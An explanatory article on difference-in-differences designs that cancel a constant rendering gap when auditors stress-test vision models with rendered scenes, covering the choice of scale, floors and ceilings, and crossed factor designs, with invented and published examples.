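# Difference-in-differences designs that cancel a constant rendering gap in simulated stress tests

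## Why auditors compare renders with renders

An auditor uses a rendered stress test to find out where a computer-vision model fails. The auditor builds a three-dimensional scene in graphics software, places a virtual camera in it, and has the software compute the picture that the camera would take. The model names the object in the picture or answers a question about it, and the auditor scores the answers. Because the auditor built the scene, they know every detail of it, including what the object is, where the lamp stands, how far the camera tilts, and what is in the background.

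A scene property that the auditor controls in this way is a *factor*, and one setting of it is a *factor value*. Camera elevation is a factor, and 90 degrees, looking straight down, is one of its values. An early example, *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), turned and shifted familiar 3D objects at random under bright, medium and dark lighting. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) varied the position, pose, size, lighting colour and background of 2,700 objects in 54 categories, producing roughly seven million images, too many to photograph in practice. Rendering also helps when real pictures are hard to get. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) tested models that report what a picture of a car's interior shows, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt. Real pictures of this kind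 are expensive to collect, and early in a car's design the interior may not exist yet.

Control over factors matters most when the auditor suspects a *shortcut*, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what makes the label correct. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard example, in which networks seem to recognise cows but fail when the cow is not on grass, because they were relying on the grass. It also describes a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess reasonably well whether a patient had pneumonia from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

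Ordinary test images do not expose a model's reliance on a coincidence in its training images, because they come from the same source and contain the same coincidence. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images laid out the same way. When the shapes moved to other corners, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were and not what they looked like.

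Photographs of cows on beaches are rare, and the ones that exist probably also differ from pasture photographs in light, distance and camera angle. In a render, the auditor can replace the grass with sand and leave the cow, the camera and the sun unchanged. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, call this using synthetic data as a "probe". The auditor changes one factor, holds the others fixed, and attributes any change in performance to that factor. They caution that conclusions from synthetic tests are only as good as the fidelity and representativeness of the simulation.

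### What a low score on renders leaves open

Suppose a model trained on photographs gets 55 percent of top-view renders right. It may be bad at recognising things from above, bad at recognising renders, or some mixture of the two, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

Renders do differ from photographs in ways that have nothing to do with the scene. A *rendering artifact* is a feature of a rendered image that a photograph of the same scene would not have. Some artifacts are obvious to a person, such as a shadow with an edge that is too clean. Others are statistical: Hofmeijer and colleagues cite work which found that synthetic images vary less than real ones in their finest detail, probably because their textures are less varied. The accuracy that a model loses to all of this together is the *rendering gap*: accuracy on real images minus accuracy on matching rendered images, at a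 given factor value. (Engineers more often worry about the opposite journey. What Hofmeijer and colleagues call the "synthetic-to-real gap" is the loss when a model trained on synthetic images goes to work on real ones.)

The word "matching" in that definition is important. *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which a model sees two pictures and has to say which objects appear in both. The researchers took a little under half of the pictures themselves and made the rest with Unreal Engine, software for building video games. Models generally did worse on the renders. Ross and colleagues note that the renders had more varied content, such as backgrounds of green marble or aluminium and sometimes a rubber duck as big as a remote control. They also suggest a domain shift, meaning that the images were unlike the ones the models had trained on. But a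 photograph of an outsized duck on green marble would be strange too. That part of the difficulty comes from the scene, so it would drop out of the comparison if the photographs showed the same scenes. Without matching photographs, we can't tell how much of the lower score comes from rendering.

One response is to assume that the gap is small. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (2021), which presents a tool for altering a 3D scene and watching how a network responds, cites earlier experiments to describe the gap between synthetic and real images as "fairly small", and treats rendered scenes as representative enough for its purpose. This may well have been reasonable for exploring a network by hand, but it is less safe as a general policy because a gap that is small on average can be large in the cases an auditor is testing.

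Sorokin and Friedl rebuilt 53 of their rendered car interiors in a real car, with a doll for the baby, and tested a BMW prototype on both versions. For 89 percent of the scene features they compared, the prototype was either right on both versions or wrong on both. The average rendering gap was therefore at most 11 points. It could have been much smaller, because cases where the prototype was right only on the photograph offset cases where it was right only on the render. For the driver's emotion and gender and the presence of a phone, the two versions disagreed just 2 percent of the time. Errors clustered in scenes with luggage in the back and scenes where a belted driver wore a black shirt. An auditor who knew only the 89 percent figure would trust the seat-belt results too much and the gender results too little.

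### Subtracting the gap

Auditors can measure how much a model's accuracy on renders drops when one factor changes, rather than the accuracy itself. The auditor picks a *reference condition*, usually an easy factor value such as a frontal view, and compares the others with it. The *within-render contrast* is accuracy on renders at the reference condition minus accuracy on renders at the other factor value. If rendering lowers accuracy by the same number of points in both conditions, that loss cancels.

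Here is an invented example, with all figures in percent or percentage points.

| Camera view | Real images | Renders | Rendering gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front (reference condition) | 90 | 75 | 15 |
| Top | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| Drop from front to top | 20 | 20 | |

The auditor usually has only the column for renders. If they took the 55 as the model's accuracy from above, they would be off by 15 points. But the drop from 75 to 55 correctly measures how much accuracy the model loses from the top view, because real images show the same 20-point drop. The auditor doesn't need to know whether the gap between renders and real images is 5, 15 or 30 points.

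Now suppose artifacts lower accuracy on top-view renders by another 10 points, from 55 to 45, perhaps because the software draws the tops of objects with a flat shine that no photograph would have. Accuracy on the real images doesn't change, so the gap is still 15 points from the front but 25 from the top. The within-render contrast is now 75 minus 45, or 30 points, while the true drop is still 20. The auditor can't tell from the two rendered scores that a third of the measured weakness comes from the graphics.

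An uneven rendering gap can also create the appearance of a weakness where there is none. A model that scores 90 on real images from both the front and the top would, with the same gaps of 15 and 25 points, score 75 and 65 on renders, and the auditor would report a 10-point weakness that does not exist. An uneven gap can also hide part of a real weakness. If the extra artifacts affect the frontal renders instead, so that the original model scores 65 from the front and 55 from the top, the contrast shrinks to 10 points and the auditor misses half of a real weakness.

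So everything rests on the *constant-gap assumption*: the rendering gap is the same at every factor value that the auditor compares. This is a different requirement from a small gap, and neither implies the other. (Whether "the same" should mean the same number of percentage points is a further question, and the answer matters when scores get close to 0 or 100.)

The black shirts look like a case where the assumption fails. Sorokin and Friedl controlled shirt colour, which was either black or white, and they suggest that a black belt is easy to overlook in simulation because it blends into a black shirt. A black belt on a black shirt is presumably harder to see in a photograph as well. If the renders make it harder still, then an auditor who compares belt detection on white and black shirts using only renders will measure the real difficulty plus the difficulty the renderer added.

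### Difference-in-differences

Economists have long worked on a closely related problem. In *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023) use the example of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Some states expanded it and others did not, and economists want to know how much the expansion raised the share of people with insurance.

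Suppose coverage rose from 80 to 88 percent in the expanding states and from 84 to 87 percent in the other states (again, invented figures). The 8-point rise overstates the effect of the expansion, because coverage was rising elsewhere too. Comparing the two groups afterwards, 88 against 87, understates it, because the expanding states started out behind. Difference-in-differences subtracts the 3-point rise in the other states from the 8-point rise in the expanding states, which gives an effect of 5 points. The 3-point rise stands in for the rise the expanding states would have had without the expansion, which no one can observe.

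That substitution is valid only under *parallel trends*, the assumption that coverage in both groups would have changed by the same amount if no state had expanded Medicaid. The groups may start at different levels. Roth and colleagues note that parallel trends allows selection bias, provided the bias is the same size in both periods. They also warn that failing to detect diverging trends before the policy does not establish the assumption, because tests for divergence often have little power.

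The constant-gap assumption takes the same form when real images and renders replace the two groups of states, and the front and top views replace the two periods. A rendering gap is allowed if it is the same size in both views. The auditor cannot observe the drop on real images, so they use the drop on renders in its place. Given the 90 percent score on real frontal images, the auditor could also predict the missing score on real top-view images. In the first version of the example, the prediction is 90 minus 20, or 70, which is correct. In the version with extra artifacts, it is 90 minus 30, or 60, which is 10 points too low.

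Comparing renders across one factor gives a single difference, such as front minus top. This comparison relies on the same assumption as the economists' difference-in-differences method but omits the second subtraction, and most published rendered stress tests do not use the economists' term. A true difference-in-differences subtracts another comparison from the first, such as the same contrast for a second model or another class of object. The result is a *second difference*.

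Suppose that model A's score drops by 30 points from the front view to the top view on renders, and model B's drops by 12. The second difference, A's drop minus B's, is 18. If rendering artifacts lower each model's score by 10 more points in the top view than in the front view, the drops on real images are 20 and 2, and their difference is still 18. The change in the rendering gap cancels because it is the same for both models. However, the auditor learns only how much more A drops than B, not how much either drops on real images. Two models with an identical 20-point weakness would give a second difference of zero. The comparison also assumes that the extra artifacts in the top view hurt both models equally, which may be easier to believe than a constant gap across views but isn't guaranteed.

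Other machine learning researchers have used difference-in-differences by name. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses it to measure how much a language model memorises of its training text. The paper defines memorisation as the effect that training on a passage has on the model's ability to predict that passage. Once the model has trained on the passage, researchers cannot observe how well the same model would have predicted it without that training.

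The simpler of their two estimators is a single difference. For a saved copy of the model, it subtracts average performance on held-out passages, which the model never trained on, from average performance on passages it did train on. This works if both sets are random draws from the same source. It can go wrong if, for example, the developers removed duplicates from the training text but not from the held-out text, since one set might then be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to memorisation. The second estimator, a difference-in-differences, takes the change in performance on the trained passages, starting just before the model trained on them, and subtracts the change on the held-out passages over the same stretch of training. This cancels any fixed difference in difficulty between the two sets, but it still requires that performance on both would have improved in parallel if the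 model had trained on neither.

Lesci and colleagues applied the second estimator to Pythia, a family of openly available language models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, using about 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 points during training. Larger models memorised more strongly and for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. The parallel trends assumption is fairly easy to accept here, because a random shuffle decided when the model would meet each training passage, and the held-out passages were ordinary text of much the same kind. An auditor who uses renders in place of photographs has no such shuffle to support the assumption.

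## What subtracts out, and on which scale

The cancellation in the front-and-top example follows from a short piece of algebra. Let R(f) be a model's accuracy on real images at factor value f, and S(f) its accuracy on matching renders (S for synthetic). The rendering gap is then G(f) = R(f) − S(f). Let f₀ be the reference condition, say the front view, and f₁ the factor value under test, say the top view. Substituting R − G for S at both views gives

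S(f₀) − S(f₁) = [R(f₀) − R(f₁)] + [G(f₁) − G(f₀)]

The left side, the within-render contrast, equals the drop on real images plus the growth in the rendering gap from one view to the other. This holds for every model and renderer because it follows from the definition of G alone. The auditor uses the constant-gap assumption only when setting the last bracket to zero.

The equation contains the growth of the gap but not its size, so better graphics don't necessarily give a better contrast. Suppose the gap is 15 points from both the front and the top, so the contrast is exact. An artist then repaints the front surfaces of the 3D objects, and the frontal gap shrinks to 5 points. The renders are now closer to photographs on average, but the contrast overstates the real drop by 10 points.

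These accuracies are averages over many objects, so the gap doesn't have to be the same for every object. If rendering lowers accuracy by 40 points on bicycles and not at all on mugs, both gaps cancel as long as the auditor renders the same objects from both views. But if the mix changes, so that bicycles make up a tenth of the frontal renders and half of the top-view ones, the average gap grows from 4 points to 20, even though the gap for each object hasn't changed.

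Economists call their version of the constant-gap assumption parallel trends. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (Renson, Dukes and Shahn, 2025) describes a way to check it without data. A researcher should reject parallel trends if some unmeasured influence biases the comparison in one period but not the other, unless several influences happen to cancel exactly. An auditor can similarly check whether each known rendering artifact is present at both factor values. A flat shine on the tops of objects is absent from frontal renders, so it is evidence against a constant gap. A slight colour cast over every image passes this check, but it could still lower the score by more points in one view than in the other.

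### Comparing two models

For models A and B tested on the same renders, subtracting B's equation from A's gives

second difference on renders = second difference on real images + (growth of A's gap − growth of B's gap)

The second difference is wrong only if the rendering gap grows by different amounts for A and B. If the extra artifacts in the earlier example take 10 points off A but only 4 off B, instead of 10 off each, the drops on renders are 30 and 6, and the second difference is 24 instead of the real 18. That is an error of 6 points, compared with 10 for A's contrast alone.

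A comparison can also make the error larger. Suppose A's gap grows by 10 points in the top view while B's shrinks by 4, perhaps because B's training images included overhead renders. The second difference is then off by 14 points. Comparing with B reduces the error only if B's gap changes in the same direction as A's and by less than twice as much.

Differencing also adds noise. With 400 independent images per score and accuracies near 50 percent, the standard error is 2.5 points for one score, about 3.5 for a within-render contrast, and 5 for a second difference. Using the same scenes throughout usually reduces the standard errors of the differences, because a scene that is hard in one condition tends to be hard in the others. Even so, an auditor who wants to detect a second difference of 3 points should expect to render many images.

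### Crossing objects with backgrounds

The second difference that bears most directly on shortcuts compares two classes of object instead of two models.

In an invented example, a model may be using grass as a cue for cows and sand as a cue for camels. The auditor renders both animals on both backgrounds. The rendering gap is the sum of an animal part (5 points for the cow and 10 for the camel, because the software draws its fur badly) and a background part (5 points for grass and 15 for sand).

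| Animal and background | Real images | Rendering gap | Renders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Cow on sand | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Camel on grass | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| Camel on sand | 85 | 25 | 60 |

Moving the cow from grass to sand lowers the score by 40 points on renders and 30 on real images, so the plain contrast on renders is off by 10. Moving the camel the same way raises the score by 15 points on renders and 25 on real images, so that contrast is also off by 10. The crossed contrast is the cow's drop minus the camel's drop. Since the camel's drop is negative, the crossed contrast is 40 + 15 = 55 points on renders and 30 + 25 = 55 on real images.

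A difference-in-differences design cancels any rendering gap of the form G(object, background) = u(object) + v(background). The object part u cancels when the auditor subtracts the result on sand from the result on grass for the same animal. The change in the background part v is the same for both animals, so it cancels when the auditor subtracts one animal's drop from the other's. Any part of the gap specific to a particular pairing of object and background remains. In a photograph, for example, sunlit grass reflects green light onto a white cow's belly. A simple renderer omits this tint, which affects the white cow on grass much more than anything on sand.

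Robustness to sand and robustness to a top view are different things to measure. A cow seen from directly above shows no face and very little leg, so a model that scores lower on such pictures may simply have less information to use, which is not a shortcut. Replacing grass with sand hides no part of the cow, but a drop in score alone is still ambiguous. *PUG* (2023) presents several data sets rendered with the Unreal Engine, including one that places every animal on every background. It discusses a model that recognises an elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum, and correctly argues that the change of background must have caused the failure. This doesn't establish how the background caused it. The museum could be dim or cluttered, the software could render museums badly, or the model could have learned that elephants do not stand in museums.

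The effect should depend on which object is in the picture only if the model has learned to associate the elephant with its usual surroundings. A dim museum should make a marble statue hard to recognise too. If the statue's score falls as much as the elephant's, the picture was just difficult. If the elephant's score falls 30 points and the statue's rises 10, the model is very probably using the room as a cue.

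The 55 points are a total, and an auditor cannot tell from renders alone how they divide between the animals. A model that loses 55 points on cows and gains nothing on camels would have the same crossed contrast. The contrast also includes any effect of how well each animal stands out against each background. A sandy camel is hard to see on sand, which would make the model's reliance on sand look weaker than it is. Unlike a photographer, an auditor working with a rendered scene can recolor the camel brown to make it easier to see.

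### Points, shares and odds

So far, a constant gap has meant a constant number of percentage points, but rendering might lower accuracy in other regular ways. The examples below apply three kinds of damage to a model that gets 90 percent of real images right from the front and 60 percent from the top.

Suppose 15 percent of the 3D assets, the digital objects from which the auditor builds scenes, have a defect that makes the model fail from every view, though it would recognise the real versions of those objects from every view. Both accuracy scores then fall by 15 points, from 90 to 75 and from 60 to 45. The gap is *additive*, so subtracting one score from the other removes it.

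Now suppose the model never recognises half of the assets, and that these are neither easier nor harder than the rest. The render scores become 45 and 30. The gap between real and render scores is now *proportional*, and it shrinks from 45 points to 30 between the views, so the within-render contrast is 15 points, half of the real drop. The ratio doesn't change, because the model keeps two thirds of its frontal accuracy on both renders and real images.

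The remaining kind can arise when a model adds up evidence for the right answer and succeeds if the total clears a threshold. If rendering removes the same amount of evidence from every image, the model still classifies images well above the threshold correctly but gets borderline ones wrong. Under a common assumption about the noise in the evidence, this shifts the *log-odds* by a constant. The odds are the number of right answers per wrong one, p/(1 − p), and log-odds are their logarithm, so subtracting a constant from the log-odds divides the odds by a constant. Scores of 90 and 60 percent correspond to odds of 9 and 1.5. If rendering divides both by 9, the odds become 1 and one sixth, which are scores of 50 and 14.3 percent.

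| | Front | Top | Points lost | Share kept | Front odds ÷ top odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 90 | 60 | 30 | 67% | 6 |
| Renders, additive gap | 75 | 45 | 30 | 60% | 3.7 |
| Renders, proportional gap | 45 | 30 | 15 | 67% | 1.9 |
| Renders, log-odds gap | 50 | 14.3 | 35.7 | 29% | 6 |

Each kind of damage leaves one measure intact and distorts the other two. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Difference in Differences and Ratio in Ratios for Limited Dependent Variables*, describe the same three calculations for economists as difference in differences, "ratio in ratios" and "ratio in odds ratios". They recommend the odds version for yes-or-no outcomes but concede that it is hard to interpret. When the outcome is rare, though, the odds version is close to an ordinary ratio. For example, a fall from 4 to 2 percent halves the score and very nearly halves the odds.

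Whether ratios cancel the gap can depend on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. In the proportional example, the model keeps two thirds of its accuracy on both real images and renders, so accuracy ratios cancel the gap. Error ratios do not, because the error rate quadruples on real images, from 10 to 40 percent, but rises by only about a quarter on renders, from 55 to 70 percent. Odds ratios avoid this problem because switching from successes to failures only inverts them.

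Odds also have a drawback when objects vary in difficulty. Suppose a model recognises half the objects 99 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent of the time, and rendering divides the odds of recognising each object by 9. The two rates fall to 91.7 and 10 percent, and overall accuracy falls from 74.5 to 50.8 percent, but the overall odds fall by a factor of only 2.8. An auditor who pools all the objects before computing odds may therefore see the shift change even when it is constant for each object. Differences in percentage points can be averaged across objects without this problem.

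Wooldridge (2023), in *Simple approaches to nonlinear difference-in-differences with panel data*, generalizes such assumptions to an "index version" of parallel trends. Applied to renders, the assumption would be that accuracy equals h(view effect + rendering effect), where h is an increasing function that the analyst chooses beforehand. The two effects need not be additive in accuracy itself. If h leaves its input unchanged, the gap is additive, and if h converts log-odds into probabilities, rendering divides the odds by a constant.

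The choice of h can change the answer a good deal. In the earlier example, the model scores 90 percent on real frontal images, 75 percent on frontal renders and 55 percent on top-view renders. Its implied score on real top-view images is 70 percent if the gap is additive, 66 percent if it is proportional, and 78.6 percent if it is additive in log-odds. The drop on real images is therefore 20, 24 or about 11 points.

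Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, derive the exact distance between the additive and log-odds predictions. They were studying whether a new school curriculum in China changed students' political attitudes, but the formula applies to any four proportions. With R₀ and S₀ for the real and rendered scores at the reference condition, and S₁ for the rendered score at the other factor value, the log-odds prediction exceeds the additive one by

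(R₀ − S₀)(S₁ − S₀)(1 − R₀ − S₁) ÷ [R₀S₁(1 − S₀) + (1 − R₀)(1 − S₁)S₀]

In the example this is 0.0135 ÷ 0.1575, or 8.6 points. The predictions coincide if there is no gap at the reference condition, no drop on renders, or if R₀ and S₁ add up to 100 percent. A model that falls from 90 to 60 percent on real images and from 40 to 10 percent on renders meets the last condition. On both, it loses 30 points and its odds fall by a factor of 6. An auditor can mostly ignore the difference between the predictions unless the gap and the drop are both large.

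The direction of a single drop is safer to infer than its size. If the rendering gap is constant on any increasing scale, a model that does worse from the top on renders also does worse from the top on real images.

### Floors and ceilings

Accuracy must lie between 0 and 100 percent, but an additive assumption can imply values outside that range. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023), a survey of these methods, gives an example in which the average outcome rises from 0.2 to 0.8 in the comparison group, while the treated group starts at 0.7. Parallel trends would take the treated group to 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, which is impossible for the average of a yes-or-no outcome.

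The same happens with renders in the other direction. If the gap is 70 points at the front, a model with real scores of 90 percent from the front and 60 percent from the top gets 20 percent of the frontal renders right. For the gap to stay constant, it would have to score minus 10 percent on the top-view renders. Its score can't go below zero, so its contrast on renders is at most 20 points, although the real drop is 30.

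On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the score for guessing. *PUG* includes a test in which a model picks between a correct caption and the same caption with left and right swapped. For pictures of a single animal, the models scored between 46.7 and 52.0 percent, where guessing gives 50. If an auditor dimmed the lights in those scenes and saw no change, that would not show that the models are robust to dim light, because their scores were already near the floor. Log-odds do not solve this problem, because they treat 0 percent as the floor.

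Ceilings probably deserve more attention than floors, because auditors choose easy reference conditions. Suppose a model scores 99 percent on real frontal images and 80 percent on real top-view images, and rendering divides the odds of a correct answer by 3 in both views. The frontal score falls only to about 97 percent, while the top-view score falls to about 57 percent. The difference between the views is then 40 points on renders, compared with 19 on real images. Rendering barely changes the frontal score because that score starts so close to the ceiling. An auditor who saw that renders and photographs scored almost alike at the reference condition might well conclude that rendering was harmless.

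### One pair of models on three scales

In some published results, the choice of scale decides which model looks weaker. One of the *PUG* data sets tests image classifiers on rendered objects from 151 of the categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each of two classifiers, ResNet50 and the more recent Swin, the results include one average score for renders that vary the camera's yaw (turning it left or right) and another for renders that vary its roll (tilting it sideways). Both averages cover many camera positions, so they are not a reference condition and a single factor value, but the arithmetic is the same. The last three columns are calculated from the published scores.

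| | Camera yaw | Camera roll | Points lost | Share kept | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 38.1 | 26.9 | 11.2 | 70.6% | 0.60 |
| Swin | 56.0 | 41.8 | 14.2 | 74.6% | 0.56 |

Swin loses more points but keeps a larger share of its accuracy. In odds, Swin again loses slightly more.

Puhani (2012) shows in *The treatment effect, the cross difference, and the interaction term* how to express such comparisons in points without assuming that points are the right scale. On a curved scale, two groups that respond identically can still show different changes in points, so the analyst first works out the difference that would have appeared anyway and subtracts it. Here, that means calculating what Swin would have scored on the roll images if it had responded as ResNet50 did. That score is 44.8 percent if responses are compared in points, 39.5 percent in shares, and 43.2 percent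 in odds. Swin actually scored 41.8 percent, which is 3.0 points below the first figure, 2.3 points above the second, and 1.4 points below the third.

The scale also matters for each model alone. ResNet50 scores 81.5 percent on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Those photographs do not match the renders, so the comparison is rough, but suppose it would also score 81.5 percent on real yaw images. Camera roll would then lower its accuracy on photographs by 11 points if the gap is additive, 24 if it is proportional, and 9 if it is a shift in log-odds. These estimates differ so much because the gap is more than 40 points, and with a gap that large, the 11-point loss describes little beyond performance on the renders.

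### When the scale makes no difference

If the gap were constant on every scale, the auditor would not have to choose one. Roth and Sant'Anna (2022), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when parallel trends holds on every scale. Their result is easiest to follow with a graded outcome, so the outcome here is the model's confidence in the correct label, from 0 to 100, rather than whether the model is right or wrong. An auditor could average the confidence itself, its square, its logarithm, or any other function that always rises or always falls with it.

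The theorem is that parallel trends holds for all of these functions if and only if it holds for the whole distribution of the outcome. For renders, this means that moving from the front view to the top view changes the share of images with confidence at or below any level y by the same number of percentage points as it does for real images, which an equal change in average confidence does not guarantee.

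Roth and Sant'Anna show that this can happen in essentially three ways. Renders and real images may have the same distribution of confidence in each view, so there is no gap to remove. The view may leave the distribution of confidence unchanged, so there is no drop to measure. Or the images may be a mixture, where only the view affects confidence for some images and only rendering affects it for the rest. The defective assets in the additive example fit the mixture, because the model recognises the real objects from every view and the rendered ones from none.

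In Roth and Sant'Anna's example of a mixture, half the workers are young, and their earnings change over time in the same way in both groups. The other half are older, and their earnings differ between the groups but don't change over time. Average earnings rise by 10.47 in both groups, and the average logarithm of earnings rises by 0.50 in both. This rather special arrangement would mean, for a rendered test, that no image is affected by both the awkward view and the graphics, which is hard to believe of a top view with bad lighting.

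The theorem also provides a test. If the distributions move in parallel, the auditor can predict the share of real top-view images in each confidence band by adding the share of top-view renders to the share of real frontal images and subtracting the share of frontal renders. Suppose the lowest band contains 2 percent of real frontal images, 10 percent of top-view renders and 20 percent of frontal renders. The prediction is minus 8 percent, and a share can't be negative, so the gap can't be constant on every scale. Roth and Sant'Anna ran the test on American wages and minimum-wage increases. Starting from 2007, the predicted share of people earning roughly 5 to 7 dollars an hour was negative, and they rejected insensitivity to scale. Starting from 2010, they could not reject it, but they note that this does not prove insensitivity.

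The choice of scale can still matter for accuracy, though auditors could easily misread their result for yes-or-no outcomes as showing that it doesn't. Accuracy is an average of outcomes that are each 0 or 1. For such outcomes, the average determines the whole distribution, so parallel trends in the average imply parallel trends in the distribution, and therefore for every transformation of the outcome.

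The theorem concerns transformations of each outcome *before* averaging. When every outcome is 0 or 1, such a transformation can only relabel the two values, which changes the percentage scale linearly. Suppose accuracy falls from 90 to 70 percent on real images and from 75 to 55 percent on renders. If a right answer earns 10 marks and a wrong one loses 5, the average falls from 8.5 to 5.5 marks on real images and from 6.25 to 3.25 on renders, a drop of 3 marks in both cases. Log-odds are a nonlinear transformation of the accuracy *after* averaging. In the same example, the odds fall by a factor of 3.9 on real images and 2.5 on renders. A gap that is constant in percentage points is therefore not constant in log-odds, and the theorem does not imply that it should be.

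### Which scale to report

Economists do not agree on a default scale. Lee and Lee favour odds for yes-or-no outcomes and report simulations in which the ordinary linear method misleads. Jun and Lee take percentage points as their baseline because the assumption is easy to see, and report log-odds estimates alongside. Wooldridge (2026), in *Nonlinear Difference-in-Differences with Repeated Cross Sections*, would also start with the linear model and try a nonlinear one as a check. When he estimated the effect of an American immigration-enforcement programme on enrolment in food assistance, the two models at first gave similar estimates, a fall of 1.9 points with the linear model and 1.7 with the log-odds model. When he allowed the groups to have different trends, the estimated falls were 3.7 and 4.6 points.

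For rendered tests, reporting both seems clearly right, since all the scales use the same scores and no extra tests are needed. Agreement between them shows only that the answer does not depend on the choice of scale, not that the gap is constant. Changing the scale also won't fix a gap that changes for some other reason. *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026) proves that log-odds and similar transformations do not remove bias from mean reversion, the tendency of unusually high or low results to move back towards the average, when the groups start out with different distributions. Auditors can create this problem by keeping only the objects that a model recognised in the frontal renders, since some of those successes will have depended on a lucky angle.

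Psychologists faced the question of scale much earlier, in memory experiments. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered studies that measure the probability of a correct response and find an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. He argued that this probability is interesting only for what it reveals about an underlying quantity, such as memory strength, and that drawing conclusions requires some account of how the two are related. A drop from 95 to 90 percent and a drop from 60 to 45 percent might reflect the same loss of memory strength. Psychologists call an interaction *removable* if some increasing transformation of the scores eliminates it.

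The second differences in this section are interactions, and a change of scale can remove the one between ResNet50 and Swin. Swin loses more than ResNet50 to camera roll when the loss is measured in points but less when it is measured in shares, so the two lose equally on some scales in between. Claiming that Swin is more sensitive to roll therefore requires justifying the choice of scale.

On renders, the cow's score falls from 80 to 40 when the background changes from grass to sand, while the camel's rises from 45 to 60. An increasing transformation of the scores can change the size of these differences but not their direction, so the crossed contrast is positive on every such scale. If the rendering gap is the sum of an animal part and a background part on any one of these scales, the crossed contrast on real images is also positive on that scale.

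The result is equally firm when two models swap ranks. Suppose A leads B by 80 to 70 percent at the reference condition but trails by 50 to 60 percent when viewed from the top. A's fall from 80 to 50 spans B's fall from 70 to 60, so A loses more on renders whether the auditor measures the loss in percentage points, as a share of the starting rate, or in odds.

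## Experiments that change one factor or cross several

An auditor can calculate a second difference only if they have rendered every combination it compares. To learn whether a sand background hurts recognition of cows more than recognition of camels, they need images of both animals on sand and on the comparison background.

In a *one-at-a-time* design, the auditor starts from a reference scene, changes a single factor, puts it back, and then changes the next. In a *fully crossed* design, the auditor renders every combination of factor values. *PUG* includes a fully crossed data set, PUG: Animals, with 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles. That makes 3,072 images of each animal and 215,040 in all. Changing one factor at a time would take 72 images per animal, or 5,040 in all. With the smaller set, the auditor could measure how much a museum background lowers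 the score for a medium-sized elephant, but not whether the background matters more when the elephant is small.

### How much the gap varies between objects

Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) presented 3DB, a tool that searches for a vision model's failures using Blender, a free 3D graphics program. They used it to test ResNet-18, a small classifier that gets 69.8 percent of ImageNet photographs right, on 3D models of objects from 16 ImageNet categories. Before changing any factors, they rendered each object in an easy pose on a plain white background. Here are the classifier's scores on eight of the objects and on ImageNet photographs of the same categories.

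| Object | Photographs | Clean renders | Photographs minus renders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 82.0 | 96.8 | −14.8 |
| Baseball | 66.0 | 100.0 | −34.0 |
| Bowl | 84.0 | 17.5 | 66.5 |
| Drill | 40.0 | 63.3 | −23.3 |
| Golf ball | 82.0 | 95.0 | −13.0 |
| Hammer | 54.0 | 65.6 | −11.6 |
| Lemon | 76.0 | 100.0 | −24.0 |
| Mug | 42.0 | 13.4 | 28.6 |

The averages of the first two columns are close, at 65.8 and 69.0 percent, but the difference in individual rows ranges from 34 points in favour of renders to 66.5 points against them. An auditor who saw only the averages would miss this variation and conclude that rendering does not harm this classifier's performance.

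These gaps reflect differences in setting as well as rendering. A photographed lemon may lie half hidden in a fruit bowl, while the rendered one sits alone on white. The easier setting probably explains why six of the eight objects do better as renders. It also makes the results for the bowl and the mug more striking, since their renders had the same advantage. However, each render score comes from a single 3D model, so the classifier may have failed on one unusual bowl and might recognize others.

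Comparing each object with itself removes the constant part of the rendering gap, but objects still differ in how far their scores can fall. The mug can lose at most 13.4 points from its clean score, while the lemon can lose 100, so the average drop across objects mostly reflects those the classifier recognised to begin with.

### Backgrounds that bring their own light

Leclerc and colleagues placed all 16 objects in 20 scenes, with random poses, positions and sizes. Average accuracy was five times lower on a grey pier than in a factory yard. Every object appeared in both places, so the mix of objects can't explain the drop. The orange and the lemon depended on the background much more than the tennis ball did. This comparison takes a second difference, across objects, although the researchers don't call it that.

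Each background was a panorama that surrounded the object and also lit it, so moving the object from the yard to the pier changed both the scene behind it and its lighting. *BYO-Eval* (2025), a Blender pipeline for testing language models that accept images, also groups the background with its lighting. An auditor could light the object with the yard panorama and show the pier behind it, but no photograph would look like that, so this would add a new rendering artifact.

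The researchers then placed the mug in 408 scenes. The classifier did best against skies, fields and mountains, and worst in indoor and city scenes. If it were using kitchens and offices as a cue for mugs, it should have done best indoors. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that it did better against some backgrounds because they were emptier. Accuracy tended to be lower for backgrounds with more edges. In some scenes the classifier reported things that weren't there. For example, its second most common answer was a birdhouse at the pond and a traffic light on the pavement.

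Clutter is a reasonable explanation, but it doesn't rule out the shortcut. A kitchen might improve results for the mug through association but worsen them more through clutter, hiding the gain. As with the elephant and the statue, separating the two effects would require testing other objects in the same 408 scenes, including some that don't belong in kitchens.

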